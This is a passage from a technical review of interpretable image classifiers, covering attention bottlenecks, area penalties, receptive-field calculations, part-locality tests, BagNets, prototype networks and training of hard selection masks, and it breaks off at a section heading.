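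Even so, more than half of the area that InfoMask marked lay outside the boxes, and it left four fifths of the boxed area unmarked. A small part of the diseased area may be enough for the diagnosis, or the network may rely on something else in the X-ray. Measuring overlap with the boxes can't distinguish these possibilities. Boxes also influenced the result, because Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues chose each method's mask threshold, and the final checkpoint among the most accurate ones, by how well the masks located disease on a separate validation set.

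### The Attentional Bottleneck

Kim and Bansal started from ChauffeurNet, a network that plans a car's path from top-down drawings of the scene. Other software detects the surrounding objects, and the system then draws the scene as a stack of images, each 400 by 400 pixels and covering 80 by 80 metres. One image shows the road map, including lanes, stop signs and crosswalks. Others show the speed limits, the route, the car's past and present positions, and the last five states of the traffic lights and of nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. The network outputs the planned path as a series of ten points.

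In the modified network, a convolutional encoder turns the whole stack into a grid of 50 by 50 locations, each with a feature vector $f_i$ of 128 numbers. Three convolutions then run in parallel on the grid. One processes each location alone, and the other two are dilated convolutions, whose filters have gaps between their weights so that they cover a wider area. The wider of the two reaches four cells, or 6.4 metres, in each direction. Kim and Bansal added the dilated convolutions because an object's importance can depend on its surroundings. For example, a pedestrian matters more when running towards a crosswalk. A final convolution and a softmax give each location an attention weight $\alpha_i$.

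The network multiplies each feature vector by its weight and attaches a position vector $v_i$, built from sines and cosines of the coordinates, because adding up the locations would otherwise erase where things were. A small network $g$ processes each result, and pooling compresses the grid into one vector:

$$z = \sum_i g\big([\alpha_i f_i;\, v_i]\big)$$

This is close to the weighted sum that Jetley and colleagues feed to their classifier. Unusually, the network also has a separate branch, in which a second encoder processes what Kim and Bansal call dense context, such as the geometry and connections of the lanes, without attention. The network attaches $z$ to every location of the second encoder's grid, and a recurrent network predicts the path step by step from the combination.

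They give two reasons for the extra branch. Drivers keep track of the overall road as well as particular objects, and forcing the road layout through the bottleneck either produced dense maps or made the predictions worse. Supplying the layout separately let the bottleneck focus on individual objects such as nearby vehicles. This split is possible because the input is drawn, whereas in a camera image a lane and the car on it occupy neighbouring pixels.

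The training data contained over 26 million examples from about 60 days of expert driving. Kim and Bansal compared their network with the original ChauffeurNet and with a version that had plain soft attention. They measured the average distance between the predicted and actual points, the distance at the last point, and the overlap with other objects. They measured sparsity by the entropy of the weights, $-\sum_i\alpha_i\log\alpha_i$. With natural logarithms, entropy is about 7.8 if all 2,500 locations have equal weight and 3.2 if 25 locations share the weight equally.

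Plain attention made the predicted paths less accurate than the original network's. The Attentional Bottleneck made them slightly more accurate than the original's, and its maps were much sparser than plain attention's. Adding a part that predicts the movements of other road users improved every measure. The dilated convolutions reduced path errors and collisions and also made the maps sparser. The position vectors made the maps sparser still and aligned them better with the objects that seemed to matter. They also made the predictions slightly worse, though still better than the original network's.

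### How far the driving map explains the driving

Kim and Bansal present their attention maps as evidence of what triggered a particular behaviour, such as a stop sign that made the car slow down, but the maps cover only what passes through $z$. Information from the separate branch reaches the path predictor unattenuated and doesn't appear on any heatmap. If the whole road-map image enters through that branch, as the design suggests, then so do the stop signs and crosswalks, and the car could brake for a stop sign that the heatmap doesn't highlight. The maps are stronger evidence for vehicles and pedestrians if these can reach the predictor only through $z$.

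This gap is awkward because Kim and Bansal criticise an earlier driving network on similar grounds. That network attended to individual objects but also received the entire scene as input, so they warn that its explanations might not be causal. Their own network still has a second input, though a narrower one.

The locality premise is doubtful too, because Kim and Bansal describe the encoder as having a large receptive field. The maps also suggest a problem, since with dilated convolutions the network tended to attend to the space between objects. An empty patch of road gives little information about when to brake, so the features there probably describe the vehicles around it. InfoMask is less exposed to this problem because its encoder is shallow. Judging by its layer sizes, each location of the original attention map depends on about 32 by 32 pixels.

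The bottleneck in Kim and Bansal's network doesn't impose a limit in bits. They trained the network with ChauffeurNet's standard losses, which don't penalize information, and they added no noise to $z$. A single real number can hold any amount of information. For example, 0.2751 stores both 0.25 and 0.71 by alternating their digits. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) proves that in noiseless networks with continuous inputs and common activation functions such as tanh, the mutual information between input and representation is infinite for almost every choice of weights. According to *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), for discrete inputs it is a constant that doesn't depend on the weights, so training can't reduce it. On a real computer the amount is finite,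 as *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) notes, but it can still be large. A vector of 128 numbers, stored at 32 bits each, can hold up to 4,096 bits.

Pooling probably still limits how much of the image reaches the classifier. Features from 2,500 locations share one vector, where they interfere with each other, and gradual training is unlikely to discover tricks like encoding two numbers in one by alternating their digits. The sparser maps also suggest that pooling has this effect, but its size is unknown, and no location is guaranteed to contribute zero bits.

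Kim and Bansal also changed the scene to see how the map responded. When they removed the vehicles ahead, attention moved to a stop sign, and when they switched a red light to green, it moved to the vehicles ahead. These shifts are sensible, but they don't show whether the predicted path depends on the places the map marks. At some intersections the map did not mark the oncoming lanes. Kim and Bansal suggest that either the driving model did not take the lanes into account or the attention map failed to explain what the model did. If the map were faithful by construction, only the first explanation would be possible.

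### Charging for area

A simpler way to create scarcity is to charge for the attended area. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *SCOUTER*, do this in a classifier that computes a separate map for every class. Each class has a vector, called a slot, which the network compares with the features at every location. A sigmoid turns each comparison into a weight between 0 and 1. The network uses the weighted features to update the slot, and after three rounds it adds up the weighted features to get the class score. If $a_i^c$ is the weight of location $i$ for class $c$, and $s_i$ is the sum of the feature values at that location, the score and the training loss are

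$$o_c = \sum_i a_i^c\, s_i, \qquad \text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} + \lambda\sum_{c,i} a_i^c$$

The sigmoid is essential here, since a charge on the fixed sum of softmax weights would change nothing.

The scores split exactly into contributions from grid locations, with no further layers afterward. Because $s_i$ is the same for all classes and never negative, the maps correctly show which of two classes a location supports more strongly. Within one class's map, though, brightness again shows only the weight, while a location's contribution also depends on $s_i$.

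Li and colleagues also train versions in which the score is the negative of the sum. The correct class should then score near zero and the wrong classes far below zero, so a bright spot on a class's map is evidence against that class. On 100 ImageNet classes, the supporting maps were largest for the correct class. As classes became less similar to it, the supporting maps shrank and the opposing maps grew. This addresses the criticism that an ordinary attention map can't show which class a location supports. However, the supporting and opposing maps come from separately trained networks, so a doctor who views both for one scan sees the evidence behind two different decisions.

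Raising $\lambda$ shrinks the maps. The table gives results for a classifier based on ResNeSt-26, a convolutional network. The deletion score measures how well the network performs as pixels are removed in order of their brightness on the map. A low score means performance drops early.

| Maps | $\lambda$ | Area | Share inside the object's box | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
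| Supporting | 1 | 0.156 | 84.9% | 0.175 |
| Supporting | 3 | 0.072 | 84.9% | 0.142 |
| Supporting | 10 | 0.048 | 92.6% | 0.271 |
| Opposing | 1 | 0.064 | 82.4% | 0.197 |
| Opposing | 3 | 0.055 | 89.4% | 0.429 |
| Opposing | 10 | 0.022 | 81.0% | 0.733 |

The tightest supporting maps fit the objects best but score worse on the deletion test than the larger ones. More of what the network can use seems to lie outside them. Part of the difference may come from the test itself, because a very small map leaves most pixels nearly tied, which makes their order of removal close to arbitrary. Scores on a companion test, which adds pixels in order of brightness, hardly changed for the supporting maps. Grad-CAM had a deletion score of 0.502, but it was applied to an ordinary classifier, so the gap reflects differences between the networks as well as between the explanations.

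Accuracy showed no clear trend with $\lambda$. On the 100 ImageNet classes, the supporting version scored 79.9% and an ordinary classifier 80.8%. On a small set of eye images with and without glaucoma, accuracy rose from 98.6% to 100%. Training became unstable beyond 100 classes. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because it gets harder to find features that appear in every image of a class and in no other class.

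Designers still add terms to the training loss to make networks more interpretable. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) does so for a network that computes driving commands directly from raw data. The effect of such a term depends on what it penalizes. A penalty on area is the same for a patch of blank sky as for an equally large patch of printed text, although the text holds far more information. It also applies to locations on a deep feature grid, and the network can move information between those locations before the penalty is computed. If the features at the beak already describe the whole bird and the water behind it, the network can keep the penalty low by attending only to the beak, without losing any of that information.

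### When context costs too much

Penalizing information can also remove evidence that the task needs. Suppose that the four species form two pairs of lookalikes, with one species in each pair living at sea and the other on land, and that four of the eight backgrounds show sea and four show land. The bird's appearance now gives 1 bit about the species and the background supplies the missing bit, but keeping the whole background still uses 3 bits. A mask that keeps only the bird scores $1-\beta$, and one that keeps both scores $2-4\beta$. For any $\beta$ between one third and 1, the best mask drops the background, and the classifier has to guess between lookalikes. A representation that could store just "sea" or "land" would keep that distinction, because it would gain 1 bit about the species for 1 bit stored, but a mask can only keep or discard whole regions.

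The road layout in Kim and Bansal's network is context of this kind. It is bulky and needed throughout the scene, so they let it bypass the bottleneck. Training the network to also predict the movements of all other road users was harder, because that task requires attention to every object. The map no longer singled out the objects that mattered for the car's own path, so they gave the task its own attention branch. A bottleneck may also make fine distinctions harder. On 100 bird species, with the larger ResNeSt-101, SCOUTER's supporting version reached 74.3% accuracy, compared with 78.0% for an ordinary classifier. Its area penalty favours one small region, which could lower accuracy when telling two species apart takes several features, though Li and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

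Penalizing information or area works best when the evidence is compact and the rest of the image is irrelevant, as with one small digit among large ones. Otherwise, the designer has to decide how much context to keep, and both $\lambda$ and the choice of what bypasses the bottleneck influence which evidence the network learns to use. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the opposing map for "cock" marked the neck feathers at a low $\lambda$ and the wattle at a high one. Each map may be faithful to its own network, but neither shows which evidence a network trained without the penalty would have used.

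## Locality: whether a feature describes only its own part of the image

The locality premise is that the features a map keeps at a location describe that location. A simple test, in principle, is to repaint everything in a picture except a bird's beak and check whether the feature vector at the beak changes. The network's architecture determines whether the vector can change at all, and training determines by how much.

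### Calculating the receptive field

The receptive field depends on two numbers per layer: the filter width $k$ and the stride $s$, which is how many positions the filter moves at each step. A stride of 2 halves the grid. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, work backwards from the output. Let $r_l$ be the number of neighbouring positions along one side of layer $l$'s grid that affect a single output unit, so that $r_L=1$ at the last layer. Then

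$$r_{l-1} = s_l\,r_l + (k_l - s_l), \qquad r_0 = 1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big((k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i\Big)$$

Each layer adds its filter width minus one, multiplied by the strides of all the layers before it.

Consider a small network with two 3-by-3 convolutions, a pooling layer that keeps one value from each 2-by-2 block, and two more 3-by-3 convolutions. Along each side, an output vector depends on 3 positions in the input to the last convolution and 5 in the input to the one before it. Pooling doubles this to 10, and the first two convolutions widen it to 12 and then 14. Each output vector therefore depends on a patch of 14 by 14 pixels, although neighbouring vectors are only 2 pixels apart. Enlarging the output grid to the size of the image gives each vector a 2-by-2 square of pixels, while 196 pixels can affect it.

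In networks with shortcuts between layers, the signal can take several paths from input to output. If the receptive fields of these paths have the same center, the largest one determines the size of the output's receptive field.

### Three figures for ResNet-50

ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, is a common backbone for models with built-in explanations. *This actually looks like that* (Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues, 2024) gives ResNet-50's receptive field as 427 pixels, while *Is Texture Predictive for Age and Sex in Brain MRI?* (Pawlowski and Glocker, 2019) gives 177. The software library *receptive field*, which accompanies Araujo and colleagues' paper, lists 483. The formula can reproduce all three figures because they describe slightly different networks.

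The standard network opens with a 7-by-7 convolution and a 3-by-3 pooling layer, each with stride 2, which gives a receptive field of $1+6+2\cdot2=11$ pixels. Four stages follow, with 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks. Each block contains one 3-by-3 convolution between two 1-by-1 convolutions, which add nothing to the field. The network halves its grid between stages. In some versions, the first 3-by-3 convolution of the new stage does the halving, so it still works on the finer grid and adds less to the field. In others, the halving comes earlier, so all the 3-by-3 convolutions in the stage work on the coarser grid. The second stage adds $2\cdot4+3\cdot(2\cdot8)=56$ pixels in the first case and $4\cdot(2\cdot8)=64$ in the second.

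| Field after | 3-by-3 convolutions in the stage | Halving by the first of them | Halving before the first of them | Smaller strides (see below) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening layers | | 11 | 11 | 3 |
| Stage 1 | 3 | 35 | 35 | 13 |
| Stage 2 | 4 | 91 | 99 | 41 |
| Stage 3 | 6 | 267 | 291 | 129 |
| Stage 4 | 3 | 427 | 483 | 177 |

Pawlowski and Glocker took their architecture from BagNets, a family of modified ResNets that shrink the image less. The last column is calculated by assuming that such a network opens with a single 3-by-3 convolution and no pooling layer, then halves the grid once in each of the first three stages. This layout is a reconstruction, but it gives the three published BagNet receptive fields of 9, 17 and 33 pixels when only the first two, three or four stages keep a 3-by-3 convolution, with just one in each. So 177 probably belongs to a BagNet with all its 3-by-3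 convolutions restored, and the usual ResNet-50 has a receptive field of 427 or 483.

ResNet-50 usually takes photographs at 224 by 224 pixels. Even with a receptive field 427 pixels wide and the usual padding, almost every vector in the final grid can depend on every pixel. The exceptions are vectors along the top and left edges, which cannot depend on the ten rows or columns furthest from them. Modules such as Squeeze-and-Excitation, which computes its channel weights from averages over the whole grid, remove even that limit, so every later feature can depend on the whole image regardless of filter size.

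### The effective receptive field

Some pixels in a unit's receptive field influence its output more than others. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measure a pixel's influence by the derivative of the unit's output with respect to that pixel. In the simplest case, where all filter weights are equal, this amounts to counting the paths from the pixel to the unit. Through three layers of 3-wide filters, the counts in one dimension are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. In two dimensions, the central pixel therefore has 49 paths (7 × 7) and a corner pixel has one.

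With more layers, the counts approach a bell curve. For $n$ layers of width $k$, the full field and the standard deviation of the curve are

$$r_0 = n(k-1)+1, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

Twenty layers of 3-by-3 filters have a field 41 pixels wide, but $\sigma$ is 3.7, so about 95% of the influence in each dimension comes from the middle 15 pixels. The full field grows in proportion to depth, while the effective field grows with the square root of depth. Luo and colleagues also derive the bell shape for random weights, under simplifying assumptions about the activation function.

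Training can widen the effective field. In a ResNet for street scenes with a full field of 505 pixels, the effective field grew from about 100 pixels across to almost 150. It also grew in a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, probably because context helps with these tasks. Strides and dilated convolutions widen the effective field too, and Kim and Bansal's driving network uses dilated convolutions.

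A small effective field doesn't guarantee locality, because pixels outside it still have some influence. Luo and colleagues draw the boundary where a pixel's influence falls below about 4.6% of the central pixel's. In the street-scene network, a circle 150 pixels across covers only 7% of the full field, which leaves 13 times as many pixels outside as inside. If thousands of those pixels turn from green to blue together, as when sea replaces grass, their small effects can add up. The measure also averages derivatives over many inputs, and a derivative describes the effect of a slight change, so it may not predict the effect of replacing the whole background of one picture.

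A weak trace can also matter because the classifier can amplify it, so that a tiny change in the feature has a large effect on the label. Suppose the sea shifts one entry of the beak's vector by 0.01 and nothing else affects that entry. If the classifier gives that entry a weight of 100, the sea adds a full point to the class score.

Long, Zhang and Darrell (2014), in *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?*, provide the best evidence that a feature does describe its own part of the image. They used an early convolutional network in which each fourth-layer feature draws on a region 131 pixels wide, in an image 227 pixels wide. They searched a database of over a million patches for those with the most similar features, and used the centres of these to replace every 16-by-16 patch of a photograph. In a picture of a cat, other cats' eyes and noses appeared in the right places. Fourth-layer features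 also identified object parts, such as a cat's left eye, with 56% accuracy, compared with 51% for SIFT, a hand-designed description of small image patches.

These features contain precise information about the centre of their field. But a vector that encodes the beak in detail can also encode the colour of the legs, so good localisation doesn't establish that a feature describes only its own part of the image. Testing that premise requires checking whether the feature also contains information about other parts.

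### Predicting one part from another

Aniraj and colleagues did this in their 2026 study of metonymy, the figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole. All the backbones they tested are vision transformers, so information can cross the entire image from the first layer.

They first divided each object into parts, such as a bird's head and wing, with an existing part-discovery method. For late masking, they passed the whole image through the frozen backbone and averaged the patch vectors inside each part. For early masking, they gave each part its own summary vector and blocked attention between parts in every layer, so that the vector could use only patches in its own part. They then trained a linear classifier on each part's vectors to predict both that part's attributes and those of the other parts.

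If locality holds, the head should predict the beak's shape much better than the wing does. Let $\text{mAP}_g^k$ be the mean average precision with which discovered part $k$ predicts the attributes of true part $g$. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a classifier ranks images with an attribute above those without it. With $\mathcal K_g^+$ for the discovered parts that match $g$ and $\mathcal K_g^-$ for the rest, part specificity is

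$$PS_g = \frac{1}{|\mathcal K_g^+|}\sum_{k\in\mathcal K_g^+}\text{mAP}_g^k \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal K_g^-|}\sum_{k\in\mathcal K_g^-}\text{mAP}_g^k$$

The overall score averages this over the true parts. A value near zero means the wrong parts predict an attribute about as well as the right one.

A low score alone doesn't prove leakage. If black heads usually go with black wings, a classifier can guess the head's colour from the wing even if no information has moved between them. Early masking prevents leakage between parts but leaves this correlation in place, so leakage has to be judged by comparing the two scores.

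The bird dataset, CUB, has 11,788 photographs and 248 attributes that each belong to one of seven body regions. CelebA has 202,599 photographs of faces and 32 attributes that belong to parts such as the mouth or hair. In the table, the DINO models and MAE learned from images without labels, and CLIP learned from images with captions. Aniraj and colleagues chose the last four models because their training or design favours local features. Two of these four have no summary vector, so they have no early-masking score.

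| Backbone | Birds, late | Birds, early | Faces, late | Faces, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| DINOv1 | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.260 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |
| CLIPpy | 0.027 | 0.057 | 0.037 | 0.261 |
| DenseSSL | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.257 |
| SelfPatch | 0.047 | – | 0.056 | – |
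| SAM | 0.017 | – | 0.094 | – |

Early masking gave higher specificity in all fourteen comparisons. For faces, specificity was 4 to 15 times as high. The paper reports a roughly threefold gap for birds, but its figures range from 1.2 to 3.7, and the difference for MAE is slight. Aniraj and colleagues attribute the lower early-masking scores for birds than for faces to real correlations, because a bird's head and wing often match in colour, while wearing a hat has little to do with smiling.

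Late and early masking differ in how they collect information as well as in what they exclude, because late masking averages patch vectors and early masking uses a summary vector. Blocking attention also puts a frozen backbone in conditions it wasn't trained on. These differences could affect the size of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain a tenfold increase that recurs across differently trained models.

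### The same problem in chest X-rays

Part specificity doesn't suit X-rays, where a fracture can occur in any bone. For these, Aniraj and colleagues take the part that gives the highest score for a finding $a$, and check whether it overlaps with the area that radiologists outlined. If $S_a$ is the set of images with the finding, $M_{k_a^*}(s)$ the highest-scoring part in image $s$ and $M_{g(a)}(s)$ the outline, the measure is

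$$\text{MPPO}_a = \frac{|\{s\in S_a : M_{k_a^*}(s)\cap M_{g(a)}(s)\neq\emptyset\}|}{|S_a|}$$

Most predictive part overlap (MPPO) is a lenient measure because any overlap counts as a success. It was applied to CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays with outlines for its small validation and test sets.

RAD-DINO, a backbone trained on chest X-rays, averaged 0.53 over ten findings with late masking and 0.62 with early masking. DINOv3's average rose from 0.49 to 0.57. RAD-DINO's score for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, rose from 0.40 to 0.90, but every backbone's score for this finding is a multiple of 0.1, which suggests about ten images. RAD-DINO's score for lung lesions fell from 0.43 to 0.36. Its average of 0.62 with early masking means that an isolated part outside the diseased area still scored highest in many cases, so correlations between regions must account for some of the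 errors.

Aniraj and colleagues then trained a two-stage model, in which one network finds the parts and a second processes each part in isolation. Its best version raised MPPO from 0.58 to 0.76 and specificity on faces from 0.017 to 0.167. A version with soft masks between the stages scored only 0.28 on MPPO, which they attribute to leakage. But its specificity on faces was also 0.167, so leakage may not be the whole explanation.

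Isolation reduced accuracy where context was useful. Mean average precision fell from 72.0 to 63.5 for faces, but only from 34.7 to 34.2 for birds. On X-rays the AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, fell from 87.6% to 81.0%. Throughput also dropped from 310 images per second to 143. Adding the two stages' scores gave the best results on all three datasets, with 88.4% on X-rays, and the paper concludes that there is no need to choose between performance and interpretability. But the first stage's scores come from unrestricted features, so the combined prediction loses the guarantee of locality that the second stage was built to provide.

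### From transformers to convolutional networks

The study tested no convolutional networks, so we can only infer whether their part specificity would be as low. Their receptive fields are large enough for leakage. In Aniraj and colleagues' earlier experiment with ConvNeXt-B, a bird mask applied late in the network did not protect the classifier from a change of background, which suggests that information travels from the background into the object's features. Parts of one object are closer together than object and background, so leakage between them seems at least as likely. However, a convolutional layer passes information only between neighbours, and influence falls off with distance. A reasonable guess is that leakage is strong between nearby parts but weaker across the frame than in transformers.

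*Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) comes closest to a direct test. It studies convolutional models that compare locations in an image with learned examples, called prototypes, and highlight the region that matches. If the match depends only on the highlighted region, changing everything outside it should not affect the similarity scores. The paper proposes a training method based on this condition. The network processes each image twice, once intact and once with the area outside the region masked by noise or grey, and a loss term penalises any difference between the two sets of scores. This encourages locality but does not guarantee it, because the receptive field is as large as before.

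Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, offer less direct evidence. They masked patches of a photograph one at a time, then all together, and compared the sum of the separate effects on the class score with the joint effect. In VGG-16, parts of the image more than 30 pixels apart hardly interacted, and interactions were stronger in deeper, more accurate networks. This fits the idea that older convolutional networks mostly add up local evidence, but it can't establish locality. Separate effects always add up in a purely linear network, so even one that blurred the entire picture into every location would pass this test perfectly.

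### BagNets

Brendel and Bethge's main contribution was a convolutional network that satisfies locality by construction. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which 1-by-1 convolutions replace most of the 3-by-3 ones, so that each vector in the final grid depends on a patch of only 9, 17 or 33 pixels across. A linear classifier scores every patch, and the network averages the scores:

$$S_c = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_c\cdot f(p_i)$$

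Here $p_i$ is the $i$-th patch, $f(p_i)$ is its vector of 2,048 numbers, and $N$ is the number of patches. The sum has the same form as in class activation mapping, except that $f(p_i)$ depends only on $p_i$, whereas the vector at a location in class activation mapping can depend on the entire photograph. The heatmap shows each patch's evidence directly, with no separate attention weight that could conflict with it.

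The patches of BagNet-33 still overlap. If the layout reconstructed above is right, they are 8 pixels apart, so a single pixel can belong to as many as 25 of them. The heatmap therefore shows exactly how much each patch contributes, but it is less precise about individual pixels.

BagNets ignore how the parts of an object fit together, but they did better on ImageNet than many people expected in 2019. With 17-pixel patches, the correct class was among the network's five highest scores for 80.5% of images, matching AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012. With 33-pixel patches, the figure was 87.6%. Hand-designed systems that counted local features had reached about 75%. BagNets were slower than ResNet-50, processing around 155 images per second compared with 570.

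BagNets' maps are faithful even when the evidence they show looks implausible. The networks recognised the tench, a large fish, partly by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up the fish for the camera. They identified book jackets by text, and so mistook a miniskirt for a book jacket in an image with prominent lettering. They labelled a picture of a cleaver "Granny Smith" because the edges of some cucumber pieces looked like a green apple.

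The drawback of this transparency is that BagNets can't represent relations between distant parts. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle. When a task depends on how parts are arranged, the network must either do without that information or use larger patches, which make its maps more ambiguous.

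### Prototypes from small patches

A prototype network explains a label by matching part of the image to a similar part of a training image. ProtoPNet, the first such network, compares the feature vector $z$ at each location with a learned prototype $p$. It scores their similarity as $\log\big((d+1)/(d+\epsilon)\big)$, where $d$ is the squared distance between the two vectors and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The user then sees a crop from each image, presented as the matching parts. With a ResNet-50 backbone, however, each vector depends on up to 427 by 427 pixels, so the crops show far less than the network compared.

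Djoumessi and colleagues replaced the backbone with a BagNet whose receptive field is 33 pixels wide and called the result Proto-BagNet. They trained it to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, in scans of 496 by 496 pixels. A patch from a full ResNet-50 covers up to 74% of such a scan, while a Proto-BagNet patch covers 0.4%. Proto-BagNet has five prototypes each for healthy and diseased tissue, and for each prototype it averages the five best matches in the scan.

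An ophthalmologist recognised all five disease prototypes as drusen from the small patches alone. On 40 scans that she had annotated, about 84% of the regions that the disease prototypes matched contained drusen. When Djoumessi and colleagues masked everything except the matched regions, the area under the ROC curve fell only from 0.9918 to 0.9916. The design almost guarantees this result, because masking distant pixels can't change a patch's features. Removing the matched disease regions was more informative. It lowered the predicted probability of drusen in diseased scans by 0.42 on average, which confirms that the model relied on them.

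The Proto-BagNet paper describes the model's accuracy as comparable to that of other models, but Proto-BagNet classified 96.8% of 498 test scans correctly, compared with 99.8% for ProtoPNet. It missed about 15 of the 248 scans with drusen, while ProtoPNet missed one. A BagNet without prototypes reached 98.8%, so the small patches explain only part of the difference. Drusen are also a favourable case because they fit into a 33-pixel patch.

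### Local maps that are hard to read

Pawlowski and Glocker extended BagNets to three-dimensional brain scans and trained them to predict a person's age and sex. They used scans of 652 healthy adults, with 131 held out as the test set. The scans had a resolution of one millimetre.

| Receptive field | Average error in age | Accuracy for sex |
|---|---|---|
| 9 mm | 5.53 years | 83.2% |
| 17 mm | 5.32 years | 84.0% |
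| 33 mm | 4.98 years | 84.0% |
| 177 mm | 3.86 years | 80.9% |

A larger field clearly improved age predictions. For sex, the best and worst results differed by four people, too few to conclude that a large field does harm.

The networks make a prediction for each location and average them, so the maps should show where the evidence for a person's age lies. But the age maps varied wildly from place to place, and a few extreme values determined much of the average. Pawlowski and Glocker found the maps harder to interpret than those for photographs, though they show maps for only two people, so this is only an impression. A reader can see from an exact sum of local terms how the network reached its answer, but learns little about the brain if the individual terms make no sense.

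The features may not have been fully local here either. The networks use instance normalisation, which normally rescales each feature map by its mean and spread over the whole scan. If it does so here, a change in one part of the brain slightly alters the features everywhere, even with a 9-millimetre field.

### Aligned features are not local features

A recent design could easily pass for another solution to leakage. Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, present a convolutional network called FA-CNN, whose raw feature maps serve as class heatmaps. The word "alignment" in the title refers to channels. Ordinary layers shuffle their feature maps, so that map 7 in one layer has no particular relation to map 7 in the next. FA-CNN keeps each map associated with the same class from beginning to end. Its layers change the features only gradually:

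$$X_L = \text{ReLU}\big((1-\beta)X_{L-1}+\beta\tanh(F(X_{L-1}))\big), \qquad \beta = \tfrac1L$$

$F$ is the layer's convolutional block, and $\tanh$ keeps its output between −1 and 1. At the end, the network assigns a fixed group of feature maps to each class and averages each group to get the class score. Farvardin and Chapman prove that the average of a class's maps is identical to its Grad-CAM map. On 100 ImageNet classes, the network reached 81.78% accuracy, while a ResNet-18 trained with a standard procedure reached 83.44%.

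None of this restricts the receptive field. The equation limits how much a layer can change a feature, but the change can carry information from neighbouring locations. FA-CNN has 24 layers, with pooling after every eight. If each layer contains one 3-by-3 convolution and each pooling step halves the grid, the final features have a receptive field 116 pixels wide, about half the width of a typical input photograph and several times the width of a CIFAR image. The skip connections probably concentrate influence near the centre of that field, as Luo and colleagues found for other networks, though Farvardin and Chapman don't measure this. In their stork example, the early maps highlight the grass and the later ones highlight the head and upper leg. The final map shows exactly how much each grid location added to the stork score, but the value at the head may depend partly on the grass around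 it.

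## Hard selection: classifiers that receive only part of the image

A BagNet keeps its features local by giving each a small receptive field. Another way to keep the sea from affecting the albatross score is to remove the sea from the image before the classifier computes any features. The classifier can then combine evidence from anywhere in the remaining image, because its convolutions never receive the removed pixels. Deciding what to remove is the hard part, and in most of the designs below, a selector network learns to do this from class labels alone.

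### Training through a discrete choice

A selector typically computes a score $s_i$ for each region and keeps the region if the score is positive, so the mask value $m_i$ is 1 if $s_i>0$ and 0 otherwise. Raising a score from 0.2 to 0.3, for example, leaves the mask unchanged. The derivative of $m_i$ with respect to $s_i$ is therefore zero everywhere except at $s_i=0$, where it doesn't exist. Training multiplies derivatives along the path from the loss back to each weight, so this zero stops the selector from learning.

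Policy gradients, a method from reinforcement learning, make the choice random and adjust its probabilities. Let $\pi(l)$ be the probability that the selector picks location $l$, and let the reward $r(l)$ be 1 if the resulting prediction is correct and 0 if it isn't. Because $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla\sum_l \pi(l)\,r(l)=\mathbb{E}_{l\sim\pi}\big[(r(l)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(l)\big]$$

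The reward doesn't need to be differentiable. The constant $b$ doesn't change the average gradient estimate, but a good choice makes the estimate less noisy. If $b$ is the model's average accuracy, say 0.7, a correct prediction multiplies the gradient by 0.3 and makes the chosen location more likely, while a wrong one multiplies it by −0.7. The signal is still crude because when a model picks six locations in turn, all six get the same multiplier, including a useless one in the sky.

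Relaxed sampling keeps the randomness but replaces the jump with a smooth curve. For a choice between keeping and dropping a region, the Gumbel-Softmax method computes

$$\tilde m_i=\text{sigmoid}\Big(\frac{s_i+g_i-g_i'}{\tau}\Big)$$

where $g_i$ and $g_i'$ are random draws from the Gumbel distribution and $\tau$ is a temperature. If the numerator comes to 0.6, the mask value is 0.65 at $\tau=1$ and 0.998 at $\tau=0.1$. A low temperature thus gives nearly hard masks, and gradients can still pass through the sigmoid.

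The straight-through estimator uses the hard mask to compute the prediction and the soft mask's derivative to train the selector:

$$m_i=\mathbb{1}\big[\tilde m_i>\tfrac12\big],\qquad \frac{\partial m_i}{\partial s_i}:=\frac{\partial\tilde m_i}{\partial s_i}$$

The second equation replaces the true derivative, which is zero. This substitution is inaccurate, but it lets the classifier work with exact zeros even during training. Training still requires processing the whole image, because the gradient for a discarded region depends on what the region contains.

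A classifier trained only with soft masks may come to depend on what the masks let through. Baumhauer, Slijepcevic and Zeppelzauer (2021), in *Bounded logit attention*, found a case of this when they applied an earlier method based on relaxed sampling to photographs of cats and dogs. The selector had to choose 8 of the 49 squares in each picture. The classifier was 96% accurate with soft masks but only 50% accurate, no better than chance, when it received just the chosen squares. They trained it for only three epochs, so longer training might have helped.

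### Classifying from glimpses

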